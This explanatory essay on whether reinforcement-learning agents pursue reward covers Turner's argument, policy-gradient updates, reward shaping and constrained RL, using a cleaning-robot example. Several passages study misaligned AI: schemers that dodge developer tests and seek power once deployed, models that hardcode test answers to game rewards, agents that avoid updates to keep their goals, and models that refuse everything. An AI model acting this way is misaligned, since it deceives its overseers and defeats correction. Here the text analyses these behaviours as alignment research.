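A reward function ranks policies, but during training each reward also changes the weights of the agent's network. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people often confuse these two roles. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes the agent as learning "to maximize a numerical reward signal", which makes reward sound like something the trained agent wants. According to Turner, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent by making some actions more likely in some situations, and the agent may end up wanting something other than reward.

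His main example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". None of those thoughts is about reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza and friends. Only someone who had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would become keener on reward itself.

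Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which hints at pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a cognition-updater button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Described this way, it's much less obvious that the robot will come to want the button pressed.

### Three claims in one slogan

Turner's argument contains three claims, and a person could accept some of them without the others.

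Training an agent with reward doesn't by itself make reward the agent's goal. For example, the agent that had been rewarded for reaching a coin kept going to the coin's old spot after the coin was moved, walking past the coin. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

Turner argues that the reward functions designers write in realistic settings don't represent goals. A reward of 1 for picking up trash strengthens whatever parts of the network recognise trash and control reaching for it, but it doesn't specify what clean floors are worth. This view is compatible with the mathematics behind the reward hypothesis, which shows that a suitable reward exists for well-behaved preferences, because Turner's claim is only about the rewards people actually use.

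The remaining claim is a prediction that systems trained with reinforcement learning won't mainly pursue the reward signal. It needs more support than the other two, because an agent could learn to pursue reward even if the definitions don't require it.

### What a single update does

Turner limited his 2022 argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. "Policy-gradient" means that training adjusts the policy directly, and "model-free" means that the agent has no built-in model of its environment to plan with. Developers also use these methods to train language models. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the basic update as a product of two factors:

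change in the network ∝ Ψ × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Ψ (psi) is a score for how well things went, such as the return. Training makes an action more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The arithmetic is simplest in a bandit problem, where the agent makes one choice and gets one reward. The policy keeps a number for each action, its logit, and actions with higher logits have higher probabilities. (The probability is e to the power of the logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions.) *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the rule for an agent that has just tried action a and received reward R:

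logit of a: add η × (1 − π(a)) × R
logit of any other action b: subtract η × π(b) × R

Here η (eta) is the step size, and π(a) and π(b) are the probabilities before the update.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The agent tries A and gets a reward of 2. A's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1, which raises A's probability from 0.5 to about 0.55. With a reward of 1, each logit would move by 0.05 and A's probability would rise to about 0.525. The reward only scales the update for the action the agent took. The network never receives the 2 as an input, and the update contains no information about what reward B would have produced.

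If B gives a reward of 1 and the agent tries it, the update makes B more likely even though A is better. A's logit still rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per attempt, because the updates from trying A are twice as large.

Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before applying the rule. With a baseline of 1.5, trying A gives a score of 0.5 and trying B gives −0.5, and both results raise A's logit by 0.025. So a reward of 1 for trying B makes B more likely without the baseline and less likely with it.

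The choice of baseline can even determine what the agent learns to do. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates, with a baseline of −1, so even the action with reward 0 got a positive score. A baseline this low strengthens whichever action the agent happens to try early, and between 5% and 22% of runs, depending on the step size, settled on the action with reward 0.

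### The robot that never tries Sham

In the original cleaning robot example, the robot gets 1 for each pick-up, and Sham earns 12, Fast 10 and Careful 6. We can treat each policy as a single action that the robot chooses at the start of a shift. Suppose the initial probabilities are 49.5% for Careful, 49.5% for Fast and 1% for Sham, and the robot tries Fast on its first shift. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, the reward of 10 raises the probability of Fast to about 72% and lowers that of Sham to about 0.87%. Sham would have earned more, but its reward of 12 can't affect the network until the robot tries it.

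The updates lead us to predict that the robot will first learn to clean, and that its later behaviour will depend on whether it ever happens to try dumping dirt. We would predict Sham if we looked only at the ranking of policies.

Convergence theorems, which give conditions under which learning is certain to reach the best policy, seem to support the first prediction. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that this kind of update, with a constant step size, makes an agent try every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* proved that it converges to the best action at any constant step size, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. If the robot in the example kept learning forever, it would therefore end up with Sham.

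Turner replies that we can learn little about real agents from such theorems. If they applied to people, a person's learning process would eventually force them to cross the world to try an extremely rewarding drug. An agent that tried every action would destroy itself long before it converged.

Learning also becomes much harder once actions have later consequences, as they do for a real robot, whose Sham is a long sequence of movements. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions in each state where the number of updates needed is at least

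(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially as 1/(1−γ) increases, and this holds even if the agent knows the exact gradient and doesn't have to estimate it from attempts. They designed the environment to be hard, so it says little about typical cases. The natural policy gradient avoids the problem when gradients are exact, but a robot that learns from its own attempts doesn't have exact gradients, and that is the situation in which Chung and colleagues saw the method get stuck.

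So training won't necessarily find a policy just because it would earn a high return. This is little reassurance, because an exploit may be easier to find than the intended behavior, as hiding dirt was for Osei's agent.

### Different rewards, same best policy

Turner cites reward shaping as a prominent case where rewards don't express what anyone ultimately wants. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, wrote down a formula for the kind that never changes the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

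F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, starting in s₀, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

All the terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), provided that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of a bicycle that gets a reward of −1 for every move and 100 at its destination. If a designer adds 3 for each move towards the destination, moving forward gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from every round trip and does best by never arriving. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive places on the route, each move back also loses 3, and a round trip totals −2, as it did before any shaping.

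Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, potential-based shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

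Another way to see why potentials do no harm is that they have the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates. Many algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state, called a Q-value. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values come from the potentials.

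Shaping supports one of Turner's points, that a single reward needn't measure how good a step is. It doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, since this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of policies. But the original and shaped reward functions may affect a real agent differently, because few agents reach the best policy, and what an agent practises along the way depends on the rewards it gets.

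Reward could also be evidence about a goal without being the goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) compares reward to the signals that update people's motivations. These signals are simple, such as the taste of food, while the things people try to achieve include truth and the well-being of their children. He proposes that the signals give the mind evidence about value, much as signals from the retina give it evidence about distance. Someone who knows that a signal is artificial can then discount it, like an optical illusion, and has no reason to seek it. The comparison with artificial agents is limited, however, because a policy-gradient update strengthens an action that led to a faked reward as much as one that led to a deserved reward.

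### The argument from selection

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, this doesn't mean it must produce agents that want reward. By the same reasoning, people would want to maximise the number of copies of their genes, because evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Most people don't spend their lives trying to do that. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

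The example of evolution shows that being selected for something doesn't guarantee wanting it, but not that wanting it is unlikely. Many people do want children and grandchildren who thrive, as one critic replied to Turner, and further selection might strengthen that desire. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they had no thoughts about it for evolution to strengthen, whereas an AI system may well have a concept of reward.

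The same critic also argued, without relying on evolution, that training favours reward-seeking. If a cleaning robot understands how people score its work, it can do whatever it expects them to reward. Whenever the scorers make a mistake, it will score higher than a robot that simply cleans. Scorers make mistakes regularly, so the difference shows up in training without unusual exploration, and each mistake favours the reward-seeking robot a little more.

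Turner replied that a capable agent can influence its own training. He imagined one that has learned to seek raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and then meets a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it eats the blueberry, training will turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries and collects fewer raspberries. An agent whose goal is to collect raspberries will therefore stay out of the maze, and training will never use the reward of 100 to update its network.

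Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can foresee the update can also foresee the reward and should go and get it. Their disagreement is about how an agent evaluates the futures it predicts. An agent that compares them by predicted reward will eat the blueberry, but one that compares them by values it has already learned may not.

### Agents that do optimise reward

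Some agents do choose actions for their reward. A program can contain a reward function and a model of its environment, simulate different courses of action, and carry out the one with the highest predicted return. A cleaning robot that plans this way would find Sham by calculation, without having dumped any dirt. A simpler case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

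Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly for any reward but needs unlimited computation, would probably pursue reward, but he doubts that real systems resemble it. He did not expect programs like AlphaZero, which search ahead and judge the resulting positions with a neural network, to pursue reward. He suggests that whether a system does so probably depends on how much of its computation consists of search.

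The boundary between planning agents and model-free agents is also less clear than the names suggest. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would move and which way it would push each box. The probes revealed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes including a promising route that the agent represented and later dropped. The researchers could steer the agent towards a different plan by altering these representations.

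The experiment shows that model-free training can produce an agent that plans. The detected plans concern boxes and squares, which fits Turner's view that agents learn to pursue things in the world. But the experiment probed only for moves and pushes, so it couldn't have detected a plan to obtain reward.

The writer Gwern goes further and argues that a model-free method can train an agent that itself optimises reward. An agent might have to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with a policy gradient learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained in the same way, but with a record of its past rewards as input and with the levers swapping from time to time. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets nothing,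 and switches to the other one, with no further change to its weights. The training algorithm is still model-free, but the network has learned its own procedure for finding reward.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had already built networks like this. They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 two-lever problems, each with 100 pulls and different odds, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new problems. It did better than two standard algorithms for such problems, but not as well as the theoretically optimal method. When they removed the previous reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

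Gwern's example shows that model-free training can produce an agent that optimises reward, but it is weaker evidence about what such training usually produces. In a lever problem, getting reward is the whole task, so nobody can distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that tries to find the better lever. The learned procedures can also be narrow. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) mentions an agent of this type that had learned to walk a simulated ant forwards and couldn't then make it walk in the opposite direction. The network in Gwern's example also needed reward as an input, which the agent in the arithmetic above never had. A language model that reads its test results while it works is closer to Gwern's case.

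### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Turner originally had another argument for his prediction. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent has them, and an agent that has just started learning doesn't know what reward is. He asked why we should expect a robot putting away trash in a blue room to think about reward any more than about blue walls.

In 2025 Turner withdrew this argument as it applies to language models. They learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have the concept of reward, and training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also worries that models have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward and may act it out. He thinks developers who wanted a model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling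 it to.

He still denies that reward is by definition an agent's goal, or that realistic reward functions represent goals. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce agents that mainly pursue the reward signal, and he has stated what evidence would prove him wrong. He argues that reports of reward hacking don't count against his view because they almost always describe specification gaming. For example, if a model writes the expected answers to a set of tests directly into its program, its goal might be to make the tests pass or to look competent, rather than to get reward.

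The defence is fair, but it makes the prediction less reassuring than it may have seemed in 2022. If the cleaning robot runs Sham all day because it likes picking up dirt, the building ends up as dirty as it would if the robot wanted reward. The robot's motive matters for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

### The behavioural selection model

Some people expect agents to seek reward, and others expect them to act on a patchwork of learned habits. The two groups largely agree on how training works, so it should be possible to compare their predictions within one model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and a co-author, 2025) attempts this. It starts from "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it.

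They draw these causes as a graph. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Arrows lead from the agent's actions to the tests and the score, from those to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence after deployment. How well a motive would do depends on how much an agent acting on it would increase that motive's influence.

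Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph. Fitness-seekers want influence after deployment, or a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would later help them get, such as more paperclips in the world. "Kludges" are mixtures of motives, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting to please the reward model, that together earn the highest reward. All three behave identically in training. Once deployed, a reward-seeker will probably keep doing whatever seems likely to score well, while a schemer will try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term aim. A kludge's behavior depends on the mixture and may stay the same as in training.

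The motive that developers intended is often missing from this list. If some of the tests contain errors, an agent that wants only to write correct code will fail them and earn less reward than one that gives the expected wrong answers. The same problem arises when the cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean room and nothing for intact vases. A robot that cares about both earns 6, while one that cares only about rooms earns 10.

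Several motives can earn the maximum reward, so the prediction also depends on which ones a network is likely to learn. Training may favour motives that are simple to represent, such as reward-seeking and scheming, in which a single aim can cover every situation. There are far more possible schemers than reward-seekers, because almost any long-term aim can motivate scheming. Acting on habit is faster than reasoning about reward, which favours kludges. Language models also keep many tendencies from their original training on text, and may never try some exploits that would earn reward.

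In these terms, much of the dispute is about how strongly and how broadly training selects. An agent with a separate habit for each kind of task fails whenever it meets a new kind, while an agent that works out what would earn reward can cope immediately. Varied training should therefore favour the general motive of seeking reward. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one habit for each may be enough.

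Developers also select among agents by testing them and retraining the ones they dislike. For example, they can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept and reveal itself, but a schemer, which cares mainly about being deployed, will refuse. Such tests could remove the reward-seekers and leave the schemers.

The model gives no probabilities, and it works least well where Turner's view is strongest. Suppose an agent is penalized a few times early on for a crude form of cheating. It may never try a subtler form that would have earned reward, and its final motives would then depend on the order of events. Mallen and a co-author concede that their model won't be very helpful if such path-dependence is common. The model also leaves out what a capable agent might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

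### Choosing rewards for what they teach

A designer who treats reward as the agent's goal will ask whether the policy with the highest return is safe. Turner advises giving up the search for objectives that are "safe to maximize", because he doesn't expect training to produce an agent that maximises them. He would instead ask what each reward will strengthen in the agent that receives it.

This makes the order of training important for the cleaning robot. The designers could start with a sealed dirt container, so that the robot has a well-practised habit of cleaning before it can dump anything. They could move the furniture and change the rooms, so that reward regularly follows cleaning and not a visit to one corner. If people give rewards by pressing a button, Turner recommends keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing it would do. He expects that an agent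 that cares about clean floors will then leave the button alone, because pressing it would train that care away.

Training instructions also affect what a model learns from reward. If a reward function favours gaming the tests, a model told to write honest code learns that disobedience is rewarded. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to match what the reward favours. The model still games the tests, but it is following instructions, so its motive to follow instructions is more likely to persist.

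This kind of advice is hard to check because designers can't easily see what a reward has strengthened inside a network, even though they can calculate how a reward function ranks Careful, Fast and Sham. Bush and colleagues needed specially trained probes to find the plans of an agent that pushes boxes around an 8 × 8 grid.

The ranking still matters. If the sealed container ever opens and the robot dumps a load and picks it up again, a reward for each pick-up will strengthen that behaviour like any other. The robot's designers should therefore correct the count even if they have first trained it to have good habits.

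## The view that limits should be written as constraints

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers have corrected the count, so that the robot gets a reward of 1 for each clean room. To keep to their limit of 0.1 broken vases per shift on average, they could subtract a penalty for each broken vase. Advocates of constraints would instead leave the reward alone and state the limit separately, so that no number of clean rooms can make up for exceeding it.

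### Return subject to a limit

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed a unified theory of it for controllers with several aims at once, such as short delays and high throughput. The model adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. Like a reward, a cost is a number that arrives at each step, and here it is 1 for each vase the robot breaks. The expected cost C(π) of a policy π is its average total cost, just as J(π) is its average total reward. The designers choose a limit d and look for the policy that solves

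maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

If we leave Sham aside for now, the choice is between Careful, which cleans 6 rooms and breaks nothing, and Fast, which cleans 10 rooms and breaks 0.5 vases on average. As before, Careful ranks first if the penalty is above 8 per vase, Fast ranks first if it is below 8, and the two tie at exactly 8.

The constrained problem has a different solution. If the robot runs Fast on a random 20% of shifts and Careful on the rest, it breaks an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 vases per shift, which is exactly the limit, and cleans an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 rooms. Running Fast more often would exceed the limit, and running it less often would clean fewer rooms.

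Many constrained problems need some randomness of this kind, though not much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With one limit, the robot has to choose randomly between two options in at most one situation.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, points out another difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, where some policy is best wherever the agent starts. With a constraint, the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. Szepesvári's example has two totals, the reward and a second total that must not fall below 0 on average. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which changes neither total, or move right, which adds 1 to the reward and subtracts 1 from the second total.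 An agent that starts on the right adds 1 to both. If the agent always starts on the left, it can never move. If it starts there three times in four, it can move on a third of those starts, because the starts on the right offset what moving subtracts.

When the environment is small and known, Altman's theory gives a direct way to find the best policy. It describes a policy by how often each action is taken in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the search becomes a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

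### The Lagrangian method

A neural network that controls a real robot faces far too many states for a linear programme. Developers often use the Lagrangian method instead, which combines the return and the limit in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The multiplier, λ (lambda), can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to maximize L and adjusts λ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ can lower L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest when λ is 0, which leaves just the return. So when λ is chosen to minimize L for each policy, the policy with the highest L is the one with the highest return within the limit.

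In practice, training repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost as its reward.
3. Measure the policy's average cost.
4. Add η(C − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and reset λ to 0 if it has become negative. Then return to step 2.

Suppose η is 7.5 and the robot learns the best policy for the current λ in every round. It begins with Fast, which exceeds the limit by 0.4, so each round adds 3 to λ. After three rounds λ is 9 and the robot switches to Careful. Careful is 0.1 below the limit, so each round subtracts 0.75. After two rounds λ is 7.5 and the robot goes back to Fast. From then on, it repeats a cycle of one round of Fast and four of Careful.

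The robot runs Fast 20% of the time across these rounds, but it never learns the mixture. If the designers stop training, they get either Careful or Fast, depending on when they stop. Knowing the right multiplier in advance wouldn't help, because at λ = 8 every mixture of the two policies scores the same. Szepesvári's remedy is to adjust λ quickly and the policy slowly, so that the policy settles on the mixture. Nearly all the published methods of this kind that Szepesvári reviewed did the opposite. In a small simulation with one state and two actions, only the slowly changing quantity settled.

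### A preference that no reward can express

The designers' limit also gives them preferences that violate independence, one of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis. Independence requires their preference between Careful and Fast to stay the same when each is mixed with the same option in the same proportions. They prefer Careful to Fast because only Fast exceeds the limit. But suppose each is given a 20% chance, with Careful making up the other 80%. The first mixture is just Careful, which averages 6 rooms and no broken vases, while the second averages 6.8 rooms and 0.1 broken vases. Both respect the limit, so the designers prefer the second, which includes Fast.

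The designers' preferences in this example also violate continuity. They prefer the 20% mixture to Careful, and Careful to Fast, so continuity requires some gamble between the mixture and Fast to be exactly as good as Careful. But the mixture is already at the limit, so any further chance of Fast, however small, exceeds it and makes the gamble worse than Careful. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* derives both violations from a similar example with four possible histories.

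A defender of reward can reply that hardly anyone accepts 0.1 broken vases but strongly objects to 0.11, so designers who think carefully may find that they want a fixed penalty for each broken vase. This is a good reply if the designers chose the limit themselves, but it is weaker if the limit comes from a contract or a regulator, because they then have to meet it whatever they think a vase is worth.

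Reward is still useful for solving constrained problems. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places these problems in a wider class that no fixed reward function can express. An agent can still solve them as a game against a second player that keeps changing the reward, much as the Lagrangian method changes λ. At any moment the agent is solving an ordinary reward problem, so better algorithms for ordinary problems help here too.

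### The case for limits over penalties

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei made an influential early case for constraints in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worried that agents learning by trial and error in the real world could make errors that hurt people. They observed that safety engineers already think in terms of hazards a system must avoid, and proposed writing the task as a reward and the safety requirements as costs with limits.

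They find two faults in penalties. First, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent safe while it learns. The Lagrangian method only partly solves this problem, since the robot in the example spent its first three rounds running Fast.

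Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which improvement no longer matters, and that a limit marks this point. Costs may carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both.

Ray and colleagues built a set of test environments, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), to measure progress. In 18 of them, a simulated robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps, on average, per 1,000-step episode, and compared each method with an ordinary agent trained only to maximize reward. Two Lagrangian methods went over the limit by only about 2% to 3% of the ordinary agent's excess, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its return. With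 a four-legged robot, they earned 5% or less.

Those figures don't show how much of the lost return was necessary for safety and how much was due to poor learning. The four-legged robot could walk well when trained without constraints, so a better algorithm might have found a policy that was both safe and useful.

More recently, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning generally, partly because sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the cleaning robot has a fourth policy, Brisk, which cleans 6.5 rooms and breaks 0.1 vases, and the designers don't want the robot to choose policies at random. Brisk is then the best policy within the limit. With a penalty of w, it is worth 6.5 − 0.1w, so it beats Careful only if w is below 5 and beats Fast only if w is above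 8.75, which means no penalty can put it first.

Designers may well want to avoid random policies. Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to justify to customers and raises questions of accountability in applications such as self-driving cars. But deciding whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties take a lot of computation to tune, because each attempt requires a full training run. In one experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as the penalty and then as the step size for updating the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. None of the penalties reached the target accurately, but 15 of the step sizes did. The Lagrangian method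 classified 84% of cases correctly, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, so the experiment is evidence that penalties are harder to tune, not that they can't meet the target.

Their remaining argument is that constraints make it easier to hold people accountable, which may matter most outside the laboratory. If someone lowers the robot's penalty from 9 to 7, the change looks like routine tuning, but the robot switches from Careful to Fast and starts breaking a vase every other shift. To get the same result with a constraint, they would have to raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.5, and anyone who read the specification could see that they had allowed more breakage.

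Ramirez and colleagues consider penalties more suitable than constraints for mild preferences and for quantities with no natural threshold, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

### Rules, machines and priorities

A requirement can be written as a limit on an average cost, or as a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) gives examples from a game similar to Minecraft, including "always avoid zombies" and making a bridge by collecting wood and iron, in either order, and then using a factory. The bridge task depends on the order of events, which a count of costs doesn't record by itself.

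Camacho and colleagues translate many such formulas into reward machines. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. Its current state and the latest event determine which reward function applies. A reward machine for the cleaning robot could have one state for "no vase broken yet", which gives a reward of 1 per clean room, and another for "vase broken", which gives no reward for the rest of the shift. These rewards don't create a limit, because the robot will still risk breaking a vase if it expects to clean enough extra rooms.

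Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the reward for the agent's mission and write the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their example is a home-care robot rewarded for quickly reminding someone to take their medication, helping them shower and making breakfast. The fastest order might violate what people expect, for example that medication comes after breakfast except on fasting days, or that the person can linger over coffee. Each rule includes a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.5, the agent reaches the goal and avoids the pit". Engineers can often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of a system's parts. The algorithm improves the policy while keeping it within the rules, but it guarantees only a local optimum, so a much better policy may exist.

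Lexicographic priority needs neither penalty weights nor thresholds. Designers rank their objectives and use a lower one only to break ties in those above it, as a dictionary uses second letters only to order words with the same first letter. If vases come first and clean rooms second, the robot runs Careful on every shift and never uses its allowance of 0.1. This ranking causes trouble when no useful policy is perfectly safe. If Careful had even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase, the robot would stay on its charger and clean nothing.

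### A cleaning gridworld and a language model

Osei added a cost to try to stop the simulated robot from hiding dirt under a rug. The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying a load when the episode ends after 40 steps. Osei calls the method constrained, but it subtracts a fixed 2.0 from the reward per unit of cost, so it is a penalty in the terms used here.

After 800 practice episodes, the new agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads to the bin, compared with none for the original agent. Both scored 23 on the sensor. The penalty probably didn't cause all of the improvement. Osei also recorded 20 episodes of proper cleaning and drew half of each training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards the original agent's, even with the penalty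 in place.

The most interesting part of the study is an exact identity. Every patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and never delivered. Over an episode, therefore,

rise in sensor count = deliveries + cost

For the new agent, the sensor count rose by 3, which equals 2 deliveries plus a cost of 1. That cost means the agent finished with an undelivered load, although Osei writes that it had stopped abandoning dirt. If training enforced a hard cap K on the cost, deliveries could be at most K fewer than the rise in the sensor count. Osei proves this but leaves testing it to future work. The identity also depends on knowing every way to cheat the sensor in advance, which is possible on a 5 × 5 grid where the designer created the loopholes.

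Developers have applied constraints to language models too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called Safe RLHF, which fits one model to people's judgements of how helpful answers are and another to their judgements of how harmful the answers are. Training then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold.

A language model can satisfy a limit on harm by refusing to answer anything. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains a model that answers questions about images, deals with this by setting two limits. A scorer estimates the probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, and the average over harmful requests must stay below the first limit. The scorer also estimates the probability that an answer is a refusal, and the average over harmless requests must stay below the second limit,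 so a model that refused everything would fail it. Each limit has its own multiplier, which training adjusts after every step.

### What a limit lets through

A limit on average harm does not control how the harm is distributed. A robot that breaks one vase every ten shifts has the same average, 0.1 per shift, as one that breaks 100 vases in one shift out of every thousand. Ray and colleagues mention two stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost reaches some level, such as ten broken vases in a shift. The other kind limits the average cost over the worst outcomes. In the worst 1% of shifts, the first robot breaks one vase on average and the second breaks ten. Such limits are harder to enforce for very rare events, because the agent may never encounter one in training.

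Limits can also be impossible to meet. If a building is so crowded that every policy breaks at least 0.3 vases per shift, λ keeps rising in every round. Eventually the λ term outweighs the reward, and the robot learns to minimise breakages and ignore cleaning. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning that the limit may be infeasible. Some methods cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when training a small language model. But a cap that is too low turns the constraint back into a penalty. With a cap of 5, Fast is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 to the cleaning robot, so it would run Fast on every shift even though it could meet the limit.

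When a limit is feasible and gets in the way of the reward, the best policy goes right up to it. The designers would have been happy with no broken vases, but they get as many as they allowed. Raising the allowance by 0.1 vases allows 0.8 more clean rooms, or eight rooms per vase, the same rate at which the penalty produced a tie. The trade-off between rooms and vases remains, but the designers now choose the number of broken vases and training determines the exchange rate.

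An agent this close to a limit will exceed it if the measurement is slightly wrong. Suppose the robot's sensor misses half of the broken vases. Fast then appears to break 0.25 vases per shift, so the robot runs it on 40% of shifts and actually breaks 0.2 per shift, twice the limit. A penalty of 10 would be even worse, because Fast would be worth 7.5 and the robot would always run it. But with a penalty of 20, Careful would still be the better policy, by 6 to 5. A large penalty can therefore be safer than an exact limit, though the robot will clean slightly fewer rooms. Designers who use a constraint can get similar protection by setting the limit lower than they need, if they have some idea how large the error might be.

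The sensor is one example of a wider objection, that a cost function is as much a proxy as a reward function. Ray and colleagues consider the criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem, since designers can get the costs wrong as easily as the reward. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and conjecture that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s will make this learning easier. They did not test this conjecture experimentally, and their reply doesn't address what happens when the reward itself is wrong.

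Under the original reward of 1 per pick-up, Sham earns 12, more than Careful or Fast, and breaks no vases, so it is the best policy with or without the limit. If the robot finds Sham early, λ stays at or near 0, and designers who monitor the constraint will see the robot meet it easily.

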